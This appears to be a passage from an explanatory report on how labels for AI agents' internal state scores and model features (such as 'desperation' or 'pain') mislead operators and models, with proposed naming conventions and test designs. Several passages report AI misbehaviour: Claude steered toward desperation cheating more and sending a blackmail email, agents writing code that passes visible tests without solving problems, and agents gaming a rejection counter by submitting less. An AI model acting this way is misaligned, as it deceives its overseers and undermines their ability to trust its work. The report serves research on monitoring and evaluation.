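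"Desperation" can refer to a person's feeling, an activation direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the score in Springdrift's state block. Researchers found that adding the direction made Claude more likely to cheat. Concluding from the shared name that a high Springdrift score warns of cheating would be a jingle fallacy. A link is plausible because repeated failures raise both the score and the direction's activity, but the conclusion would need evidence that the score rises when the direction becomes more active, or that it predicts cheating by itself.

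The opposite error, which Truman Kelley named the jangle fallacy in 1927, is to assume that two things differ because their names do. Springdrift's desperation, frustration and pressure scores all depend partly on failed tool calls. An operator who sees all three rise might take them for three separate warnings, when a single burst of failed calls could have raised them all.

### How a label can produce its own evidence

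In McDermott's day, a variable's name could mislead people but had no effect on the program. A language model receives variable names as part of its input, so a misleading name can also cause the model to generate text that seems to confirm it.

If a model reads "fear: 80%" and writes that it is afraid of making another mistake, an observer might take this as proof that the variable measures fear. That reasoning is circular, because the designer's choice of the word "fear" may have caused the model to write that sentence.

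Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Let F be the hypothesis that the variable tracks something like fear in the model:

`odds(F | fearful text) = odds(F) × Pr(fearful text | F) / Pr(fearful text | not F)`

Suppose the observer starts by giving F a 10% chance. With the word "fear" in its input, the model might write fearful text 90% of the time if F is true and 85% of the time if F is false, since it can pick up the word either way. The text then raises the probability of F only to 10.5%. An observer who forgets that the model read the label might assume that fearful text would appear just 5% of the time if F were false, and would then raise the probability to 67%. These figures are invented, but they show how an observer can become too confident in F by underestimating how easily the text could appear if F were false.

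If the scaffold saves the fearful log entry in the agent's memory and shows it to the model in the next session, the model may write more fearful text even after the designer has renamed the variable. The observer might then think that the fear had persisted without its label.

Observers are prone to this error for reasons that have little to do with variable names. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding from superficial cues, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that only resembles what a mind would produce, as people see faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know the text came from a program.

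The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that people who use ELIZA soon lose the impression that it is an agent, whereas with current language models the impression lasts. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even consistent performance would not prove the impression correct, since better text could strengthen the ELIZA effect. They also accept that some psychological descriptions of AI may be accurate. The circular inference would still be a problem, because it would lead an observer to the same conclusion whether or not the variable tracked anything like fear.

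### Human-like language in research papers

Researchers have measured how common such language is. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, adapted a measure called AnthroScore. It hides the word for the system in a sentence and has a small language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

`A = log( [Pr(he) + Pr(she)] / Pr(it) )`

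If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2, A is log 1.5, which is above zero. The sentence therefore counts as anthropomorphic, meaning it describes the system in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it contained at least one such sentence.

| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing papers, 2007–2022 | 5% | 11% |
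| Computer science papers, January 2023 – December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those mentioning large language models, January 2023 – December 2024 | over 40% | 48% |

The first row comes from a different archive, so the gap between 11% and 34% does not show a sudden change at the end of 2022. Within language processing, the rates were highest for papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue, and lowest for older topics such as syntax. Interpretability researchers name a model's internal features, so the habit is common where a misleading label could be especially harmful.

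These figures describe wording and do not show that the authors or their readers believed anything false. A single sentence is enough for an abstract to be counted. Ibrahim and Cheng also think human analogies have been productive, and credit these analogies with helping to inspire methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. But they argue that the field relies on such analogies too heavily and neglects alternatives. That is an argument about research strategy, which word counts cannot settle.

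### Names that change what people expect

Evidence that names affect people's conclusions comes from other fields. In Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's study of code reading, misleading names hardly lowered students' average score, but the students could check what a name suggested against the code.

Real programs can have misleading names too. In a small experiment published in 2017, Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson asked developers to work out what functions from production code did. The variables had either their original names or single letters. For half of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to names that were poor or even misleading. Readers at least know that a single-letter name won't help them understand the code.

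Product names in cars are a closer comparison to a mood score in a log, because drivers cannot inspect the software. In 2019 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems, identifying each only by its name. All five required the driver to pay attention. 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four, was the system designed for hands-free driving on certain roads, so the names gave people a poor idea of how the systems differed.

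The survey measured what people expected, which might not match how they would drive. "Autopilot" was also already famous as a Tesla product, so some of the difference may come from the product's reputation rather than the word. Testing an invented name would have separated the two. Even so, the result is better evidence than McDermott's argument for the claim that a name can lead people to overestimate a system they can't examine.

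Human-like names may also help people. Lee (2026), in *Agentic Social Affordance Framework (ASAF)*, argues that roles such as "designer" and "release manager" let an operator keep track of many agents by drawing on familiar ideas about jobs. Lee suggests the benefit becomes important at around four to seven agents, when the operator's working memory starts to run out. Among open-source projects that use this approach, one organises 147 agents into company divisions, and another, Edict, gives its agents government posts from Tang dynasty China.

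Lee offers this as a theory with hypotheses still to test. The threshold is a rough estimate based on research into human memory. Lee also predicts that people will supervise agents differently according to their roles, which could be useful or harmful. It would be harmful if an operator checked a "quality assurance" agent less often because its title suggests care, since the title doesn't make the agent more careful.

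### Should intermediate tokens be called thinking?

Many current models generate a long stretch of text before their answer, which developers commonly call "thinking" or a "reasoning trace". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop using these terms. Citing McDermott, they treat them as modern wishful mnemonics, and they prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces".

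Kambhampati and colleagues start with how developers train models like DeepSeek's R1. Software checked R1's final answers to synthetic problems, and training made the model more likely to produce outputs that ended correctly, whether or not each intermediate step was valid. A model could therefore learn to write text that leads to correct answers without being a sound argument for them. They report that studies which checked the logic of such traces found it flawed.

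DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a solution as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no internal state of the kind that changes when a person has an insight. After it writes the word, the only difference at its next step is one more token in the context. This shows that "aha" need not mark an insight, but it doesn't rule out that something inside the model led to the word. Concept injection experiments have found that a model's words can sometimes depend on a specific change in its activations. Similar experiments could test whether "aha" does.

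The name also influences what researchers measure and improve. If the tokens are called thoughts, a longer trace looks like more effort, and a more readable trace looks like an improvement. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training partly because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Another group claimed that its model, Searchformer, had become "more optimal" than the standard search method A* because its traces were shorter. But A* guarantees the best solution, so a shorter trace cannot mean a better solution.

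People who call a model's intermediate tokens "thinking" can point to a real effect. Kambhampati and colleagues do not dispute that generating these tokens improves accuracy, and a field for written reasoning helped in Lin's sorting task. Unlike "intermediate tokens", the word "thinking" also helps users predict that a model will do better on a hard problem if they let it write more first.

But the word implies both that the tokens help produce the answer and that a person can read them to find out how the model reached it. These claims need different evidence, and good evidence for the first can make the second seem established too, which is a version of the jingle fallacy. Incomplete traces can still be informative, and an operator may spot an agent planning to cheat in one. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the agent isn't cheating, since Claude's written reasoning sometimes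 stayed composed when steering made it cheat more.

Kambhampati and colleagues limit their objection to the raw text a model produces before its answer. They exclude tool calls, which have effects outside the model, and the polished summaries that some companies show instead of the raw text. They also don't object to studying how the raw text helps the model itself. A scaffold that stores raw text, summaries and tool calls in a single field called `thoughts` would hide the differences between them.

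### Labels on a model's internal features

The software that finds features inside a model only numbers them, so they start with the kind of name McDermott recommended. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, ideally with one concept each. Another language model often writes the labels by summarising what the texts that activate a feature have in common. A label such as "pain" is therefore a guess based on examples, and the feature may respond to something else that the examples share.

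Tagliabue and colleagues checked such labels in three models before building their own pain direction. They ran painful and control sentences through the models and made 15 comparisons under each set of conditions, such as physical pain against painless sensations. They took the 50 features that differed most in each comparison and kept those that appeared in at least three. None of the 110 remaining features reliably tracked pain. One that appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons was labeled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience".

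Of the seven features with the most relevant labels, "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one became active, and only in one or two comparisons. None became active when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the painful sentences. Yet the information was evidently in the models, since they completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain". Someone who monitored a model by watching the features labelled "pain" would have missed that information.

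This was a preliminary check of one concept, and its method could have missed a weak pain-specific feature. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread across features with other labels, that the autoencoder may not separate it cleanly, or that the model may have no distinct representation of it. The check shows that a label can fail but doesn't measure how often labels fail in general.

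The name of the researchers' own direction could also mislead readers, because much of the direction's ability to separate painful sentences from controls could come from vocabulary. They repeated the method with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The embeddings scored 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The embeddings did not reproduce the language models' stronger response to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering, so vocabulary alone does not explain that result.

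The model's behaviour fits the name "pain" less well. Pain normally makes people and animals seek relief. Given a choice between a button that "relieves your pain" and a switch connected to nothing, the 32-billion-parameter model chose relief 86% of the time without steering, 81% when steered along a random direction, and 56% when steered along the pain direction. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction may resemble inescapable pain, which can make animals stop trying to escape, and they call for separate tests of this idea. But if either choice would count as evidence of some kind of pain, we cannot use this test to tell whether "pain" is the right name.

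Replacing every such label with a number would lose information too. The "desperate" direction in Claude became active in response to both an eviction notice and repeated failures on a coding task. The word helps researchers see what these cases have in common and predict where else the direction might become active. If they knew the direction only by a number, they would have less reason to test it with an eviction notice.

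## How should state variables be named, and how can a name be tested?

A developer can give a number in a state block an evocative label, an operational label, a placeholder or a newly coined word. No published experiment appears to have compared all four on the same variable, so the evidence for each is indirect. The choice also depends on whether the developer wants the label to inform the model or change its behaviour.

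### Labels that steer and labels that inform

Evocative labels are short and easy to remember, but the most interesting argument for them is that they could steer an agent well. Brady suggests that if models learned their representations of emotion from human writing, then human wisdom about coping with emotion is the right resource for shaping those representations. Springdrift therefore gives its agent advice such as to work only on what is within its power and to write down what it knows and does not know. The word "pressure" in the state block could lead the agent to apply this advice, while a count of rejections might not.

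Nobody has tested this argument directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Guilt messages improved agents' conduct in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, but the messages contained much more than a hormone's name. *the word upset makes models act upset* reports a lumber-company experiment in which an instruction containing the word "upset" made many models sound frustrated. "Desperation" also seems a poor word for encouraging restraint, since adding a desperation direction to Claude's activations made it cheat more.

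A developer who wants an agent to slow down after repeated failures can write "after three rejections, stop and ask the operator". A colleague can review that sentence and check whether the agent follows it. The effect of a label like "pressure 60%" depends on associations that nobody wrote down and that may differ in the next model. If the label steers the agent, the score is also less useful as a measurement, because printing it changes the behaviour it is meant to track.

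Operational labels give the model and the operator something to investigate. For example, `output_gate_rejections: 4` points to a particular filter, whose log they can read. But plain reports of failure can activate some of the same internal directions as emotional words, so these labels aren't neutral. They might also show an agent which filter to satisfy, and the agent could keep the count low by submitting less work. A precise name also becomes false if someone changes the formula without renaming the variable.

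Placeholders avoid false suggestions, and substituting one for a variable's name, as McDermott recommended, is a good way for designers to check their own claims. But placeholders often make models less accurate, and an operator can't interpret "var0: 34" without a key. Adding a definition solves much of this problem, although the words in the definition have their own associations. Placeholders work best where a name has little to convey, as when El Kandoussi used neutral names to tell agents apart.

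### New words for machine states

In 2026 one writer proposed renaming emotion directions in cases where a model uses them for something with no clear human counterpart. The writer suggested replacing "desperate" with "protenus", from a Latin word for moving forward, and "calm" with "inhibitor". The writer cited two transcripts from the blackmail tests on Claude. With "calm" suppressed, the model wrote 1,431 words of reasoning full of distress. With "desperate" added, it wrote 781 words with much less distress and sent the blackmail email a minute earlier. The writer argued that desperate people tend to reason badly, so a direction that leaves planning intact should have a different name.

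Two transcripts are weak evidence, and some desperate people plan very clearly. The same direction also responded to an eviction notice, and the name "protenus" would hide that connection. "Inhibitor" is an ordinary word, but it implies a specific mechanism, and the steering experiments showed only that more "calm" led to less cheating and blackmail.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue more generally for coining words. They say a new label reminds researchers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine.

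Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for new words over longer descriptions in existing words, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat". This argument is weaker for scaffold variables, because a state block has only a few of them and each already has an exact formula.

Typing a coined word into a prompt is also very different from teaching it to a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4B new words for seven concepts, including short answers and flattery, by training only the numbers that represent each word. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples.

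If a developer prints only "protenus: 34", the model can infer the meaning only from the spelling and context. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes earlier work in which replacing one word with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine-translation performance on average.

Even a trained word can acquire a meaning people wouldn't expect. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, and Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

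Hewitt and colleagues test a new word by replacing it with the model's own explanation of it and measuring whether the behaviour stays the same, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Developers could similarly test a coined state variable such as "protenus" by printing its definition instead. If the agent then acted differently, the word would be affecting it in a way the definition didn't capture.

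### A proposed convention

An operational label with a short definition seems the best default for most state variables. The following convention is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

1. Put the source, unit and time window in the name, as in `output_gate_rejections_count_last_5_cycles`.
2. Keep a glossary with each variable's formula, range and date of last change. Generate every definition the model sees from this glossary, so that the prompt never contains two versions. If a new formula changes what the number means, change the name too.
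3. Save the exact text the model received in each run. Le similarly recommends that researchers report key names along with their prompts, schemas, decoding software and parsing rules.
4. Let the name on an operator's screen differ from the one the model sees only if the glossary records both. Otherwise, an operator who sees "setbacks" on the screen and "I feel desperate" in the log has no way of knowing that the model read the word "desperation".
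5. Use a mental term only after writing down what result would show it to be wrong.

The last rule allows mental terms. Ibrahim and Cheng also favour using human-like descriptions alongside other kinds. A developer could keep the name "desperation" only if the score predicts shortcuts on new tasks better than a plain count of failures does.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a demanding test of this kind. The researchers injected states such as pain, fear and joy into models' activations and compared the models' reports with a control that provided only the text. Where the reports named the injected state, the control mostly named it just as often, so the reports were poor evidence that the models had detected it.

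One test offered eleven possible answers. An injected state counted as specific only if its own answer shifted the most in more than 1/11 of trials and shifted more on average than the answers for other states. Some results were more favourable to self-reports. With an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights), Qwen completed "Right now I feel" with fear in 24% of trials at one injection strength, and never from the text alone.

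### Springdrift's scores under new names

Applied to Springdrift, the convention might give these names:

| Current name | Proposed name | What the new name loses |
|---|---|---|
| Desperation | `tool_gate_setback_points_latest` | The warning that the agent may be tempted to take shortcuts |
| Calm | `low_failure_points_halflife_4_cycles` | The suggestion that the agent should stay steady |
| Confidence | `case_match_success_points_recent` | The idea that a low score means unfamiliar work |
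| Frustration | `failure_rework_budget_points_last_cycle` | The hint that the current approach isn't working |
| Pressure | `combined_setback_points_latest` | The link to the agent's commitment to act on principle under pressure |

All the new names use "points" in place of the misleading percent sign. A simpler name for the desperation score, such as "recent_rejections", would be wrong, since failed and repeated tool calls also raise the score.

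Choosing the names also exposes problems with the scores. "Latest" is vague because the desperation score combines counts from the last cycle with streaks that may have started much earlier. A developer could avoid this by printing the counts separately. "Recent" is vague because Brady doesn't give the time window for the success rate. A developer could also drop the pressure score, because it is calculated entirely from the other four.

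The new name for calm includes a half-life because about half the score's weight falls on the last four cycles. The glossary should also note that the score levels off at 85, not 100. The 83% reading during the output-gate fault was therefore almost as high as calm normally gets, but an operator could not have guessed this from the word "calm" or the percent sign.

### Crossing the label with the value

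To test whether a new name changes an agent's behaviour, a developer can run the agent with the old name and the new one, setting the variable to a low value and a high value under each. This two-by-two design has four cells. The outcome in this example is the share of runs in which the agent takes a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The figures are invented.

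| | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Operational label | 10% | 30% |
| Evocative label | 14% | 50% |

The label effect is the evocative rate minus the operational rate at the same value:

`label effect at low value = 14 − 10 = 4 points`

`label effect at high value = 50 − 30 = 20 points`

The value effect is the rate at the high value minus the rate at the low value under the same label:

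`value effect, operational label = 30 − 10 = 20 points`

`value effect, evocative label = 50 − 14 = 36 points`

The interaction measures how much the label effect depends on the value:

`interaction = 20 − 4 = 16 points`

The difference between the two value effects is also 16 points (36 − 20). If the effects simply added up, the rate with the evocative label and the high value would be 10 + 4 + 20, or 34%. The other 16 points come from combining the evocative label with the high value. A developer who tested the names only at the low value would have found a 4-point difference and might have dismissed it.

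These results would show that renaming the variable to "desperation" leads to more shortcuts, mostly when the score is high, which is also when an operator most needs the agent to behave well. They would not show that the operational label is neutral, because a high score still triples the rate of shortcuts under that label.

Detecting the interaction takes more runs than detecting the label effect. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the label effect at the high value would be about 7 to 33 points. The interval for the interaction would be about 0 to 32 points, so the test could not clearly rule out that the effects are simply additive. A developer would need roughly 205 runs per cell for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

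The scaffold can change the value by overwriting the number just before printing it. Related text has to change too. In Springdrift, raising desperation from 0 to 80 should also raise pressure by 36 points, and the arrow at the end of the line should show that pressure is rising. The agent's history should be compatible with either number, because a high score after a record with no problems might look like an error.

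This procedure measures the effect of the printed number, not of the failures behind it. To separate the two effects, a developer could run all four cells twice, once with failed calls in the history and once without.

*Under Pressure* (2026) used a suitable task. It gave models coding problems with a constraint that they could not honestly satisfy in general, but a shortcut could pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. It varied the emotional tone of a follow-up message, but some versions also changed the instructions. The "pressure" message said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the "calm" one asked for the most truthful answer. A rename test could keep the task, give every run the same follow-up message and change only the state block.

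### Ruling out other explanations

Any single word may have quirks of its own, so a test should include several words for each type of label, such as "desperation", "despair" and "distress" against "setbacks", "failures" and "rejections". If only one of the three emotional words increases shortcuts, the result applies to that word, not to evocative labels in general. Replacing a name with a synonym can also affect performance. In the code-completion task of Shen and colleagues, all four models did worse with names similar to the originals than with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini completed 76% of the functions correctly with similar names and 84% with placeholders.

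The labels should also have the same number of tokens. The names `desperation` and `tool_gate_setback_points_latest` differ in length and information as well as emotional tone. A closer comparison is between `desperation_points_latest` and `setback_points_latest`, after checking how each model splits them into tokens. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) similarly limited every emotional addition to one sentence of five to eight words.

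Extra text can affect a model's accuracy even when the text serves no purpose. When Shen and colleagues added a block of code that had no effect on the program, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions fell from 78% to 64%, while three other models lost less than one point. If one label in a test comes with a definition, the other should therefore have one of the same length.

A placeholder such as "var0" helps show which label is responsible for a difference. If an agent takes shortcuts in 50% of runs with "desperation", 30% with "setbacks" and 31% with "var0", the emotional word probably increased the rate. If the rate with "var0" were 49% instead, "setbacks" would more likely have reduced it, perhaps by indicating what to investigate.

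The developer has to rename the variable everywhere the model sees it. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes consistent renaming, which preserves the links between uses of a name, from scrambling, which breaks them by replacing each occurrence independently. If the developer changed "pressure" only in Springdrift's state block, the variable would lose its link to the agent's character specification, and any change in behaviour might come from that mismatch rather than from the new name.

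In another control, the scaffold shuffles the values so that each run shows one from a different run. The values keep the same overall range but no longer describe what the agent has been doing. If the agent performs just as well with shuffled values, it probably wasn't using the information in the score. If "desperation" still increases shortcuts, the effect doesn't depend on the score being accurate.

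A test needs repeated runs because a model can respond differently to the same input. Across Le's three runs on GSM8K, the effect of the long schema key had a standard deviation of 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.7 points for the DeepSeek model. Le also compared the conditions on the same problems, so differences in difficulty could not be mistaken for an effect of the key.

A test of a variable's name should count the agent's shortcuts, tool calls or requests for help, not how often the agent repeats the name. In one version of the lumber-company experiment, the user's story mentioned that an upset parent called the user Kathryn. Several OpenAI models then politely addressed the user as "Kathryn" while remaining warm, and a program that counted names recorded the models as upset. Counting the word "desperate" in an agent's log could cause the same mistake.

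A result for one model may not hold for another. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that Gemma's most frustrated replies contained emotional self-talk, with words like "struggling", while GPT-5.2's were almost entirely technical. A little extra training cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. An update that users barely notice could therefore remove a label's effect or create one, so the developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

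### Testing the names on people

The developer can also test the same names on the people who will read them. Each volunteer sees the same logs with one of the names, assigned at random, and estimates how likely the agent is to take a shortcut on its next task. The developer could also ask volunteers what the number measures and whether they would inspect the agent or the filter first. The developer then compares the volunteers' predictions with what the agent did.

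All the logs should come from agents that read the same label, because the label may have changed the agents' behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agents read the operational label, "setbacks", and took shortcuts in 30% of runs when the variable was at its high value. If volunteers who saw "setbacks" predicted 35% on average and those who saw "desperation" predicted 60%, the emotional name would have made predictions less accurate. But if the logs came from agents that read "desperation" and took shortcuts in 50% of runs, the comparison could favour the emotional name, since 60% is closer to 50% than 35% is.

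Small changes in what people see may have limited effects. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more multifunctional, but no other main effect remained significant after correction for testing six outcomes. Researchers studying names should therefore choose their main outcome in advance. Prediction accuracy is a good candidate because each prediction can be checked against a right answer.

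The logs should at first leave out the agent's own remarks about its state. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) distinguishes between people describing AI systems in human-like terms and the systems describing themselves that way. A log that contained both "desperation: 80" and "I feel desperate" would mix the two, and the developer could not tell which had influenced the volunteers.

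The two tests may favour different names. If "desperation" helped operators predict the agent's behaviour but also made the agent take more shortcuts, the developer could show that name to operators and "setbacks" to the model, and record both in the glossary.
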